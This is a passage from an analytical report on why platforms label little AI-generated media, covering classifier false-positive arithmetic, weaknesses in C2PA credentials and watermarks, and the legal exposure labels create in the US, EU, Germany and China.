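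*Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025) recommends quarterly policy reviews, user research in different regions, training for moderators and clear appeals procedures. It doesn't estimate the cost, but most of these tasks need permanent staff.

Handling complaints could easily cost more than the computing. TikTok recently labelled an average of nearly 7 million posts a day, up to July 2026. If one label in a thousand led to a complaint, and each complaint took five minutes to review, TikTok would need about 70 reviewers working eight hours every day. The true number depends heavily on how many labels are wrong. A company of TikTok's size can afford 70 reviewers, but a small platform with the same complaint rate would also have to pay for the research and the appeals system, with less revenue to cover them.

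### Could platforms do it if they wanted to?

Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, thinks the obstacle is priorities. "Tech platforms have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow," Quinn said in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Quinn is not neutral, because IPTC wants platforms to use its vocabulary. "Tomorrow" is unrealistic for a system that signs every version of every video, but much closer to the truth for one that only reads credentials. Meta publicly committed to helping people recognise photorealistic AI content in February 2024, two years before the March 2026 audit in which Instagram missed most of the test images.

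In Indicator's October 2025 audit, Google and Meta regularly missed files made with their own generators. These failures are the best test of the cost explanation, because a company should do best with its own files if outside obstacles are the main problem. Lost metadata is a weak excuse for Google, whose watermark is designed to survive when metadata is lost.

The work may still be hard, because the team that builds a generator may have little contact with the team that runs uploads, and connecting two large systems takes time. That would fit TikTok's results in October, when it succeeded only with videos from its in-app tool, where AI's involvement is already known. But a company's managers can choose to coordinate their teams without waiting for C2PA to finish its specification.

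Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI told Indicator that companies should name any real technical obstacles so that others could help solve them. A platform could name several obstacles to preserving credentials in video, but it would struggle to name one that prevents it from reading a metadata field that Pinterest already reads.

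## Are the signals reliable enough to put a label on a post?

A platform that can read a signal may still hesitate to label posts, because some labels will be wrong. A wrong label makes viewers doubt a genuine photograph and angers the photographer, who might bring a legal claim. Classifiers carry the greatest risk of mislabeling because they rely on the content alone. Credentials and watermarks usually come from the generator and rarely appear on the wrong file, but they can still lead to a misleading label.

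### What a 1% error rate does to 100 million uploads

Suppose a platform receives 100 million uploads a day and runs a classifier on all of them. The classifier flags 90% of AI-made posts (its recall) and 1% of all other posts (its false positive rate). If AI made 10% of the uploads, the classifier flags 9 million posts correctly and 900,000 incorrectly. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are AI-made, is about 91%.

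If only 1% of uploads were AI-generated, the same classifier would produce 0.9 million correct flags and 0.99 million false ones. Precision would fall to about 48%, so if a platform labelled every flagged post, more than half the labels would be wrong. A platform can't tell how reliable its flags are unless it knows what share of its content is AI-generated.

Even in the better case, 0.9 million false labels a day add up to about 330 million a year. If one in ten affected users complained, and each complaint took five minutes to review, the platform would need more than 900 reviewers working eight hours every day. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), users saw AI labels on over 360 million items on Facebook and over 330 million on Instagram in 29 days of October 2024. Meta relied on metadata and users' own disclosures for those labels, but if 1% of them were wrong, almost 7 million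 items were mislabelled.

Raising the classifier's threshold would reduce false labels but also lower recall. For 99% precision at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1% if AI made 10% of uploads, and about 0.01% if AI made 1%. Such low rates are also hard to verify. As a rule of thumb, a classifier that makes no mistakes on 1,000 genuine posts could still have a false positive rate as high as 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 genuine posts with no mistakes by the classifier, and many studies use far fewer.

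### Text: low error rates on long passages

OpenAI withdrew its text classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy, but that is a poor guide to current products. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) of the University of Chicago compared three commercial detectors and one open-source detector. They took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news articles, novels, CVs and restaurant reviews, and had four AI models each write a counterpart to every passage.

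Pangram, one of the commercial products, wrongly flagged at most 0.75% of the human passages in any genre and missed at most 2% of the AI ones. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged up to about 2.4% of the human passages. The open-source detector, trained on text from the much older GPT-2, wrongly flagged 31% to 78%.

The headline figures are close to a best case. Jabarian and Imas picked the threshold that gave each detector its best result in each genre, using the same passages on which they then reported the errors. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A platform has to choose its thresholds before it knows which posts are AI-written. Jabarian and Imas also propose a more practical method, called a policy cap, which first sets a tolerable rate of false accusations, say 0.5%, and then measures how much AI text the detector still catches. Only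 Pangram met that cap without losing much of its ability to find AI text.

Epoch AI, a research group, ran a test closer to normal use, with each product's default settings and the versions available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, mostly fiction. All three caught nearly everything AI models wrote from a short prompt. The detectors did worse when the models imitated a real author's style from five sample passages. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. In scientific writing, each missed about a quarter or more.

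Zero errors in 495 passages is an excellent result for a teacher or an editor, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. On a platform with 90 million genuine posts a day, that rate would mean 540,000 false flags daily. The passages were also about 500 words long, far longer than a typical caption or comment. And platforms have mostly promised to label images and video, where classifiers perform much worse.

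### Images: what happens outside the laboratory

Image detectors that score almost perfectly on standard test sets often fail on pictures from social media. Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and Karageorgiou found this with images from major platforms in *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025), though they improved several detectors considerably by changing how each one processes a picture.

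The newer *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on pictures people had seen online. It used 600 AI-made or AI-edited images, many of which had circulated as evidence for false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers checked the evidence for every image. Ten specialised visual detectors caught 28% of the AI images on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. General-purpose AI models, when simply asked for a verdict, caught 52% and wrongly flagged 6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best overall result, catching 60% and wrongly flagging 1.6%.

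Combining several detectors would have limited benefit, because they tend to miss the same images. For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the 24 detectors classified the image as real.

The general-purpose models also relied on information outside the picture. Gemini's recall on 126 images fell from 78% to 60% when the researchers cropped out the surrounding post, including its captions and other text. Another model, Kimi K3, identified a fake image of the Hollywood sign burning partly by using the fact that the sign had survived the fire. Such facts are useful to a fact-checker, but a platform also has to judge pictures of events from an hour ago and of private events that no model could have information about.

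The collection leans towards fakes good enough to attract fact-checkers, so detectors would probably catch more of the ordinary AI pictures in a feed. However, its real photographs lean towards news, while most people post pictures from their phones. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran twelve detectors on real smartphone photographs, 9,115 of them in most cases. Several detectors wrongly flagged at most 11% of the photographs when their thresholds were set on images from older AI generators, but between 17% and 91% when the thresholds were set on recent AI images.

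These thresholds balance the two kinds of error equally, and a platform would choose a more cautious setting. But when von Stryk and Keuper allowed only 1% false positives on a separate set of recent images, no detector caught more than 3.8% of the AI-generated ones.

The two researchers suspected that modern phones cause false alarms by using neural networks to sharpen and combine exposures. Their data can't show whether this is true, since only 0.03% of the photographs in their full collection came from phones released in 2021 or later, and the detectors failed on ordinary pictures from older phones.

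Better training data may solve part of the problem. *SSAFE* (2026) describes a detector that correctly identified 98.3% of recent genuine photographs after training on 10,000 selected images. The same design identified only 30% after training on a different set of 50,000. A platform has a constant supply of fresh posts to train on, so it could plausibly beat most academic detectors. Still, wrongly flagging 1.7% of 90 million genuine posts a day would produce about 1.5 million false labels daily.

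### Video: what compression removes

Many video detectors look for faint statistical traces that a generator leaves in the pixels, but compression discards this kind of fine detail. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, measured the effect on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them made or altered with AI. They re-encoded each video between one and 20 times, with settings copied from real uploads to six services, including Instagram, TikTok and X. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best of 18 detectors caught 14% of the fakes.

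To find the cause, the researchers compared AUC scores, which give the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. One leading detector's score fell from 0.93 to nearly 0.5 within five re-encodings. Another's dropped from 0.74 to 0.63 before any compression, because it was tested on new generators and subjects.

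People did no better. More than 200 volunteers judged 22 of the clips and were right 55% of the time, and AI specialists were no more accurate than undergraduates. A platform therefore can't rely on reviewers to settle a complaint about a label just by watching the video.

The test is hard on detectors in one respect, because about 60% of its videos had been re-encoded five or more times, like a clip that people have shared for weeks. A video straight from a generator has not been re-encoded this way when it reaches the first platform, which can run its classifier before compressing the file. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports a detector whose average AUC stayed above 0.92 on two test sets after one round of fairly strong compression.

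Other detectors catch far fewer fakes after one re-encoding. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports results for five AI models trained specifically to recognise fakes. They caught 46% of AI videos of crisis events in the standard versions and 30% after one re-encoding. When the researchers also cut the resolution and frame rate and added a made-up news badge, the models caught 1.4%. Platforms would therefore have the most trouble with reposted news clips, where labels are especially important.

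### What the companies' own classifiers can do

Academic tests mostly cover detectors that anyone can download. Companies have more data and may have better systems. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own image and video classifiers could be about 95% accurate on known generators if nobody has altered the file to fool them, though they call this speculation. They also note that people will trust a classifier's mistakes more as it becomes more accurate.

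*Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study, reports 89% precision and 85% recall on real posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Precision depends on the share of AI-made posts in the test, and would be lower on a platform with less AI content. In Meta's training data, 15% of posts were AI-made. If the test had the same share, the false positive rate was about 1.9%.

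The researchers also classified posts as AI or genuine largely by whether the text or comments mentioned AI. An AI picture that nobody had identified would count as genuine, so some apparent false positives may have been correct detections. But the AI posts in the test were mostly ones that people had recognised or admitted to, which may be easier to catch.

The table applies these error rates to the same 100 million uploads. The tests used different content, so the rows show the rough scale of the errors but can't be used to rank the systems. For Microsoft, the calculation assumes a 5% error rate on both AI-made and other content.

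| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate | False labels a day if AI made 10% | Precision if AI made 10% | Precision if AI made 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 1% | 0.9 million | 91% | 48% |
| Average specialised image detector | 28% | 12% | 10.4 million | 21% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash on images | 60% | 1.6% | 1.4 million | 81% | 28% |
| Best video detector on re-encoded clips | 14% | 1% | 0.9 million | 61% | 12% |
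| Microsoft's estimate for known generators | 95% | 5% | 4.5 million | 68% | 16% |
| Meta's classifier | 85% | about 1.9% | 1.7 million | 83% | 31% |

None of these systems could label every post it flags without making hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day. But a classifier can be accurate enough for uses other than labeling individual posts. Meta ran its model on posts with more than 500 views, added up the results for each account, and showed accounts with excessive AI content to fewer new and occasional users. It exempted accounts with high engagement.

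Judging whole accounts makes single errors much less harmful. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of genuine posts at random, the chance that it flags six out of ten posts from an honest account is far below one in a million. In practice the errors will cluster, because a classifier that wrongly flags one picture by an artist with an unusual style will probably flag the next one too. Users are also less likely to notice a lower ranking than a label, so Meta would get fewer complaints, but users who don't notice the decision can't appeal it.

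### "Made with AI": an accurate signal and a misleading label

Metadata from an editing program involves no such guesswork, but Meta had problems with it too. In May 2024 the company began labeling posts "Made with AI" when it found industry-standard AI markers in an image file or when users disclosed AI use. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on their photographs.

In *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024), the photography news site PetaPixel describes its test of Instagram's AI label. When it removed a tiny mark from a photograph of Istanbul's Galata Tower with Generative Fill, an AI tool in Adobe Photoshop, Instagram added the label. When it removed the same mark with any of three other Photoshop tools, no label appeared, although the results looked the same. PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made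 With AI’* (2024) reports that a beach scene shot on 35mm film got the label after the photographer removed a single speck.

Photoshop correctly recorded the use of Generative Fill, which is an AI tool, and Instagram read the record correctly. The problem was the label's wording, "Made with AI", which many people would take to mean that a model had produced the whole picture. Meta acknowledged that the labels on minor edits surprised many creators, according to the summary of its account in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. Meta then changed the wording to "AI info", as Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reported.

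The label "AI info" is true of both a retouched photograph and an invented one, which makes it fairer to photographers but less informative for viewers. IPTC's metadata vocabulary is more specific, with separate terms for media made entirely by a model and for composites with AI-made parts. A platform could use these terms to distinguish a retouched photograph of a beach from an invented one, but not to distinguish the removal of a speck from the removal of a person. For such edits, Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers where the picture was edited and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original.

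### Missing and forged signals

When ordinary cropping or saving removes a credential, the AI label can disappear too. If most AI posts carry a label, people may assume that everything without one is real, including AI posts that have lost theirs. Young and colleagues warn that as credentials become common, people may also start to distrust content without them. That would hurt anyone who films a human rights abuse on a phone that doesn't sign its videos.

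Forgery is a more direct threat, because credentials are meant to be impossible to change unnoticed. In April 2026, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. One of the researchers works for the US National Security Agency, which had published guidance on credentials the year before. They studied the specification, several validators and the conformance programme, and used formal methods, which involve describing a protocol mathematically and searching for ways an attacker could defeat it.

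The researchers identified two security promises in the specification: a validator should detect any change to the manifest or to the protected parts of the file. They added three goals they considered essential: the signer and the validator should agree on the time stamp, all conforming validators should give the same result, and a validator should detect changes anywhere in the file. They concluded that C2PA met none of the five.

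They fault the rules around the cryptography, not the cryptography. For example, the rules don't require validators to check whether a certificate is still valid. After someone showed that a Nikon camera could sign an AI-made image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one conforming validator still accepted the signature and another rejected it, and neither reported the revocation.

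The team also found that an attacker can replace a credential's time stamp without being noticed, and that signers may leave some data unprotected for privacy reasons. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the location unprotected, so a validator displayed a false location without any warning. Credentials can also stop working too soon. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

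Golaszewski and colleagues add that the conformance programme certifies products without a technical review. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3 of the specification, but version 2.4 addressed none of the rest. The researchers advise against relying on credentials yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

In those uses, people need proof that a picture is genuine. A platform needs much less evidence to label a post as AI-made. The label doesn't depend on where or when someone made the file, and a person who wants to pass off an AI video as real has no reason to forge a credential that names an AI generator. The flaws are therefore much more serious for notices that a camera took a picture than for notices that AI made it.

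Some people, however, would like genuine pictures to carry an AI label. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. The trouble with Meta's label shows why platforms should worry about this. A genuine photograph with one trivial AI edit carries an accurate record of AI use, and a politician could point to the resulting label to dismiss an embarrassing picture as fake. Stricter signature checks would not help because the signature is valid, but more detail about the edit would.

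### Microsoft's answer: show only what is certain

Young and colleagues listed the results a validator could get if a generator had used a credential, a watermark and a fingerprint together. Only 20 of the 60 possible combinations justified high confidence, and those 20 fall into two groups. In one, the file still has its manifest, the signature is valid and the hash matches. In the other, the manifest is gone, but a watermark leads to a stored copy of it, and the hash in that copy matches the file.

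They therefore recommend that generators pair credentials with watermarks, and that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, while investigators who understand the limits could see the weaker evidence. These recommendations come from employees of Microsoft, a founder of C2PA, and centre on C2PA manifests. But the reasoning is sound, because only a matching hash proves that a file is exactly the one the signer described.

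This rule would mainly cover files that come straight from the generator and leave out much of what circulates on platforms. Re-encoding changes the hash, so an AI video that someone downloads from one platform and posts on another fails even if its watermark is still readable.

The standard is also stricter than a simple AI label requires. Viewers need an exact match if they want the full editing history, but a watermark in a recompressed copy can show whether AI was involved. The watermark may not show how much of the picture AI made, so a platform that relied on it alone would have to word the label cautiously.

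### Why companies kept watermark detectors secret

Companies have had a good reason not to release their watermark detectors. Anyone with unlimited access to a detector can test altered files and learn from each result, which security researchers call an oracle attack. This can help them remove a watermark or forge it on content where it doesn't belong.

Credentials avoid this problem because they are signed with a secret key and checked with a separate, public one. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) compares the tools on three properties: surviving ordinary changes to the file, resisting forgery, and letting anyone check. Credentials resist forgery and anyone can check them, but an ordinary change to the file detaches them. Watermarks survive such changes, but their owners have to restrict who can check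 for them.

Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company owns the SynthID watermark, so they had an interest in defending secrecy, but they also looked for a way to end it. In their design, a program computes a compact description of the image, signs it, and hides the description and signature in the image as a watermark. Anyone could then check the signature and compare the description with the image. They proved that the design works if its parts are good enough. But it needs descriptions that an attacker can't match with a different image, and current AI models don't provide them.

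A watermark's owner can share its decoder with platforms without releasing it to the public. For classifiers, Young and colleagues suggest giving trusted partners a limited number of queries and an answer without a confidence score. The owner of a watermark could offer a large platform similar terms, with a much higher query limit. Young and colleagues also suggest using several watermarks or separate keys before opening a detector to everyone, as some companies did in 2026. A platform can therefore fairly cite secrecy as an excuse only if it has asked for a decoder and been refused.

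### Content that arrives already marked

Many of these objections are weaker when the generator has already watermarked the file. A classifier's false positive rate depends on how closely genuine content resembles AI content. A watermark's designer knows the pattern in advance and can calculate how often it would appear by chance. This is why Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) say in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that watermark detectors can often guarantee a maximum false positive rate when classifiers can't.

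The watermarking method of Kazempourradi and colleagues wrongly flags unmarked content at most once in a million checks, or at most about 90 times a day among 90 million genuine uploads. A platform that checked for all 44 watermarks on C2PA's list to the same standard would get at most about 4,000 false flags a day, compared with 900,000 from the classifier in the example. Even if AI made only 1% of the uploads, and only 40% of those carried a readable watermark, about 99% of the platform's flags would be correct.

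Susser and colleagues still think watermarks are better for measuring how much AI content a platform carries than for judging individual posts, because people can remove them and some generators don't add any. Both are good reasons to expect many missing labels, but neither makes the labels that do appear less reliable.

Credentials from the big AI services, the platforms' easiest source of AI labels, are also among the most secure, because popular generators mostly run on company servers. Young and colleagues have the most confidence in manifests that a company creates and signs on its own servers, where users can't tamper with the software. They trust credentials from personal computers and ordinary cameras less, because the owner controls the device.

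A platform could avoid most of the remaining problem with minor edits by first labeling only files whose metadata describes them as entirely AI-made, and leaving edited photographs for later. Someone could still try to get a genuine picture falsely labeled as AI-made, so the platform would need to let people appeal.

The objection that signals can be forged applies most strongly to unsigned metadata. A platform worried mainly about reliability would therefore start with signed manifests, but in March 2026 Instagram seemed to read only the unsigned field.

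## Does labelling expose a platform to legal claims?

If a platform puts an AI label on a photographer's genuine picture, the photographer can complain to the platform and might also sue. A platform that searches its uploads for AI content may also find frauds and fake nudes, and if it leaves them up, a court could later ask why. Either risk could persuade a company's lawyers that doing less is safer.

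Both worries have some basis in law, more in the European Union than in the United States. But no platform is known to have paid damages for a wrong AI label, and the rulings so far give platforms better reasons to word labels carefully than to leave them out.

### Why a label may fall outside Section 230

In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' messages, partly because Prodigy moderated them. A service that never looked at its message boards would have been safer from legal claims. Congress responded a year later with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. One of the law's stated aims is to remove "disincentives for the development and utilization of blocking and filtering technologies".

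Section 230 bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and it protects a platform from liability for restricting access, in good faith, to material it considers objectionable. A platform can therefore usually leave an AI video up or take it down without being liable. This seems to hold when software makes the decision. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that in *Ryan v. X Corp.* a federal court in California held that Section 230 protected X from claims over a suspended account, even though X had allegedly used AI to select the account for suspension.

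Neither protection clearly covers a label, because a label doesn't restrict access to anything and the platform may count as its author. The definition in Justia's *2017 US Code* (2017) covers anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. A platform that puts "AI-generated" on a post has created those words, even if the user created everything else. This is an inference from the text, since the best-known suit over a platform's labels ended without a ruling on this point.

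If the inference is right, American law protects a platform more clearly when it hides a suspected AI post than when it leaves the post up with a label. A label would also be safer if it repeated someone else's statement. For example, the notice "OpenAI signed this file and recorded the use of generative AI" mostly repeats what OpenAI stated in the manifest, so the platform could argue that the information came from OpenAI, though no court has tested that argument. LinkedIn's credentials panel is already close to this kind of label.

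### Suits over fact-check labels

Fact-check labels are the nearest American precedent. In *Stossel v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (N.D. Cal., 2022), the journalist John Stossel sued Meta and the fact-checking group Science Feedback for defamation over labels on two of his Facebook videos about climate change. One label read "Missing Context" and the other "Partly False Information". Each had a button that led, after another click, to a Science Feedback article. Stossel alleged that his advertising revenue had fallen from about $10,000 a month to about $5,500 after the second label.

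The court dismissed the case, holding that the labels were opinions protected by the First Amendment and that the linked articles disclosed the facts behind them. It also struck the complaint under California's anti-SLAPP statute, which is meant to end weak suits over speech on public issues early and lets the winner seek legal fees. Because the defamation claim failed anyway, the court did not decide whether Section 230 protected Meta. The legal blog post *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Its Fact-Checking Explanations* (2022) treats the ruling as another example of linking to sources turning a statement into an opinion that nobody can sue over.

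Meta also won a case brought by Children's Health Defense, a group that campaigns against vaccines. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected the group's claim that Meta's warning label and fact-checks broke the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising (Ninth Circuit, 2024).

These victories may not carry over fully to AI labels. Saying that a video lacks context is a judgement, but saying that a model produced a picture is a factual claim, which the photographer may be able to disprove with the original file. In a dispute between two makers of security software, Enigma and Malwarebytes, the Ninth Circuit held that calling a competitor's program "malicious" and a "threat" was closer to a statement of fact than to an opinion. It took a different view of the vaguer term "potentially unwanted program", as *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?* (2024) recounts.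 By the same reasoning, "AI info" would be safer for Meta than "Made with AI".

A defamation claim requires more than a false statement of fact. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, the statement must also be about the plaintiff, reach someone else, harm the plaintiff's reputation and involve some fault by the speaker. A claim can fail solely because the statement isn't about the plaintiff. In *Hayes v. Facebook*, a 2019 case cited in the *Stossel* ruling, the court held that a notice calling a link malicious was about the link, not the person who posted it. Most people with a wrongly labelled holiday photograph would probably lose for the same reason, and would struggle to show harm to their reputation.

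A photojournalist would have a better case, because the label implies that they passed off an invented scene as news. The claim would then depend heavily on how much the platform was at fault. As a public figure, Stossel would have had to show that Meta knew its statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Private individuals usually need to show only carelessness. Keeping the label after the photographer had sent in the original file would be much harder to defend than an honest first mistake. A working appeals process therefore reduces legal risk as well as the number of wrong labels.

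A platform can also lose money on a case it eventually wins. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's immediate appeals from rulings that partly denied it Section 230 protection. The case wasn't about AI labels, but a platform that loses an early argument over Section 230 in a western state may now have to litigate much more of the case before it can appeal.

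### A court case over a wrong AI flag

A Chinese court has dealt with the problem more directly. A user surnamed Tang posted a text of just over 200 characters about holiday jobs and learning to drive. The platform, which required users to label AI content, decided that Tang had used AI without disclosing it. It hid the post and banned Tang from posting for a day. Tang appealed to the platform without success and then sued for breach of contract.

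The Beijing Internet Court agreed that the platform could check posts for AI content and act on what it found. According to the translation in China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*, the court would normally expect a user to produce drafts or source files, but it accepted that nobody keeps drafts of a short, spontaneous answer. Since the platform controlled the detection software, it had to explain the result. The platform submitted the algorithm's official registration, but the court could not connect it to the dispute. The platform's human reviewers had looked for very obvious signs of human emotion, and the court found this test unscientific and unconvincing.

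The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the violation from its records. Tang hadn't asked for money. The platform appealed but withdrew the appeal, and in September 2025 the court published the ruling as a "typical case", a model that guides other judges without binding them. 上游新闻's *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026), a November reprint of a Chinese state television report, added that the platform had refused to explain its detection method because it was a trade secret. Judge Gao Ya said platforms could not rely on commercial secrecy alone to refuse an explanation.

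Restoring one post takes almost no work, but explaining millions of classifier scores would be hard, because developers often can't say which features of a file produced a score. A platform with a signed manifest or a watermark match can tell the user exactly why it acted. If other courts follow the Beijing ruling, platforms will face legal risk mainly from labels based only on a classifier. The ruling doesn't settle whether a wrong label alone would be a breach of contract, because this platform also hid the post.

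### Whose statement is a label in Europe?

The EU's Digital Services Act protects platforms from liability for information that users provide, but as in the United States, this protection may not cover labels that the platform writes.

A German ruling about search engines shows how a court might reason. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I issued a preliminary injunction against Google because its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely connected two publishing companies with subscription scams. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court treated the summaries as Google's own content for three reasons: Google's system had worded them itself, they contained claims that none of the linked pages made, and the publishers had nobody else to sue. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each repetition.

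All of this could describe a label that a platform adds because a classifier flagged a post. The platform writes the label, the user's post contains no such claim, and the user can hold only the platform responsible. The comparison works less well for a label based on a manifest, because the claim comes from the company that signed the file. But this is reasoning by analogy, and the ruling isn't final. Security Management reports that Google will appeal. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, thinks courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm are moving in the same direction and expects Germany's Federal Court of Justice to take up the question.

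The Munich court also gave Google's text less protection as opinion because an algorithm had produced it, so the text did not express anyone's convictions. Meta's successful defence in California might therefore be weaker in Germany if software applied the label.

German courts have ruled against fact-check notices. In *Endurteil v. 09.04.2024* (2024), Munich's higher regional court (OLG München) ordered a platform to correct its records, which had counted a user's post as a violation after the platform classed it as misinformation. The court added that repeated labelling creates a presumption that the platform will do it again, which makes it easier for a user to get an injunction. In another dispute, the magazine Tichys Einblick sued the fact-checker Correctiv over a check it had carried out for Facebook. A paper from the German Bundestag cites a May 2020 newspaper headline reporting that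 the fact-check had to be deleted. Correctiv was the defendant in that case, but a platform that writes its own AI labels would have no partner to share the blame.

### Does looking for AI content create liability?

In the United States, labelling mostly doesn't expose a platform to legal claims. Section 230 protects platforms from claims over users' content even when they know about that content, and since 1997 courts have applied it to platforms that had been told about a harmful post. There are exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property, where a platform's knowledge can matter.

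Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a platform loses its protection from liability for a piece of content if it has actual knowledge that the content is illegal and fails to remove or block it quickly. For damages claims, the platform only has to know of facts that make the illegality apparent to meet the knowledge requirement.

The knowledge that obliges a platform to act must be about illegality, and most AI content is legal. If a classifier flags a video of a finance minister, the platform learns that AI probably made it, which is equally true of satire. If a reviewer then sees that the minister is recommending a fraudulent investment, the platform knows enough to be required to act. A flag on a realistic nude of a named person is stronger evidence of illegality, though a court would have to decide whether the flag alone was enough. The platform usually learns much less from reading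 a credential, because a manifest doesn't show whether publishing the file is lawful.

Under Article 7, a platform does not lose its protection solely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily, diligently and in good faith. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion about YouTube in 2021, holding that automatic checks for copyright infringement did not by themselves give YouTube the kind of knowledge and control that would end its protection. However, Article 7 does not cover a platform's decision to ignore what it finds.

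Article 8 prevents governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users post. Together, these rules give platforms a small advantage if they don't search for illegal content, because they don't gain knowledge through searches and can't be punished for failing to search everything. But users can also give a platform actual knowledge by reporting a post in enough detail, and a platform with millions of users constantly receives such reports. Avoiding AI detection would therefore protect it only from knowledge of posts that nobody has reported.

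The Act's procedural duties are a more practical burden. When a platform restricts a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, Article 17 requires it to tell the user why and whether it used automated tools. Article 20, which exempts small companies, gives users at least six months to complain free of charge and bars platforms from deciding those complaints by software alone. A large platform with a high rate of false labels therefore couldn't replace its human reviewers with a second classifier.

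It is less clear that these duties apply to an ordinary AI label. Article 17 covers restrictions on visibility and gives removal, blocking and demotion as examples, but doesn't mention labels. Platforms have reported some labels to the EU's public database anyway. A platform clearly has to give reasons if it shows labelled posts to fewer people, so labelling posts without demoting them would probably reduce its obligations.

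### The risk of doing nothing

Leaving AI content unlabelled also carries legal risk, mostly when the platform helped make it. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes *Bouck*, in which a court refused to let Section 230 block claims against Meta over a third party's content. Katten lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think the ruling could make it easier to sue platforms that offer advertisers generative AI tools, because a plaintiff could treat the platform as a creator of a false advertisement just by showing that its tool generated the ad.

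If the plaintiff instead accused the platform of knowingly helping the advertiser, the lawyers think knowledge from routine review would probably not be enough, which is further evidence against the fear that detection creates liability. *Bouck* is an early ruling that assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and it concerned Meta's role in the advertisements, not a missing label. Still, Section 230 seems to protect platforms least in advertising, where Resemble AI's October study found almost no disclosure of AI use.

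Labelling an intimate deepfake would do little to protect a platform from legal claims. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. A platform that labelled the image instead of removing it would still be breaking the law. Quinn Emanuel also discuss a January 2026 class action over sexualised images from Grok, but that case concerns the making of the images. No known judgment holds a platform liable simply for failing to put an AI label on a user's post.

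### How much can liability explain?

No damages awards are known, but some claimants may have received settlements, which are often confidential. No platform is known to have publicly given liability as its reason for not labelling, and the companies that answered journalists' questions about missing labels in 2025 gave other reasons. But a company that feared lawsuits would have little reason to say so publicly.

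Meta's use of labels suggests that it did not consider the legal risk too great. It showed users AI labels on hundreds of millions of items in a single month, and for years it put "Partly False" labels on posts, including some by people who could afford to sue.

Fear of being wrong may reasonably explain why platforms are cautious with classifiers, and perhaps why they word labels vaguely, but it doesn't explain well why they fail to label marked files. Truth is a defence to defamation, so YouTube would take almost no legal risk by labelling a video that carries Google's own watermark, yet Google regularly failed to label files from its own generators in October 2025. Fear of being wrong explains even less well why platforms strip credentials, because a platform that keeps a credential is passing on someone else's statement, which is what Section 230 protects most clearly.

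## Why does a platform gain little by adopting before the others?

Platforms may leave readable marks unread and strip the credentials they receive because reading and keeping them brings little benefit until others do their part. Cost and legal risk do not explain this behavior well. A credential is useful only if a generator or camera attaches it, platforms keep it and viewers understand it. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or something compatible with it.

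In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed that expectations can decide which products succeed under these conditions. If buyers expect a network to stay small, they don't join, and it stays small. The same product could succeed if buyers expected the network to grow.

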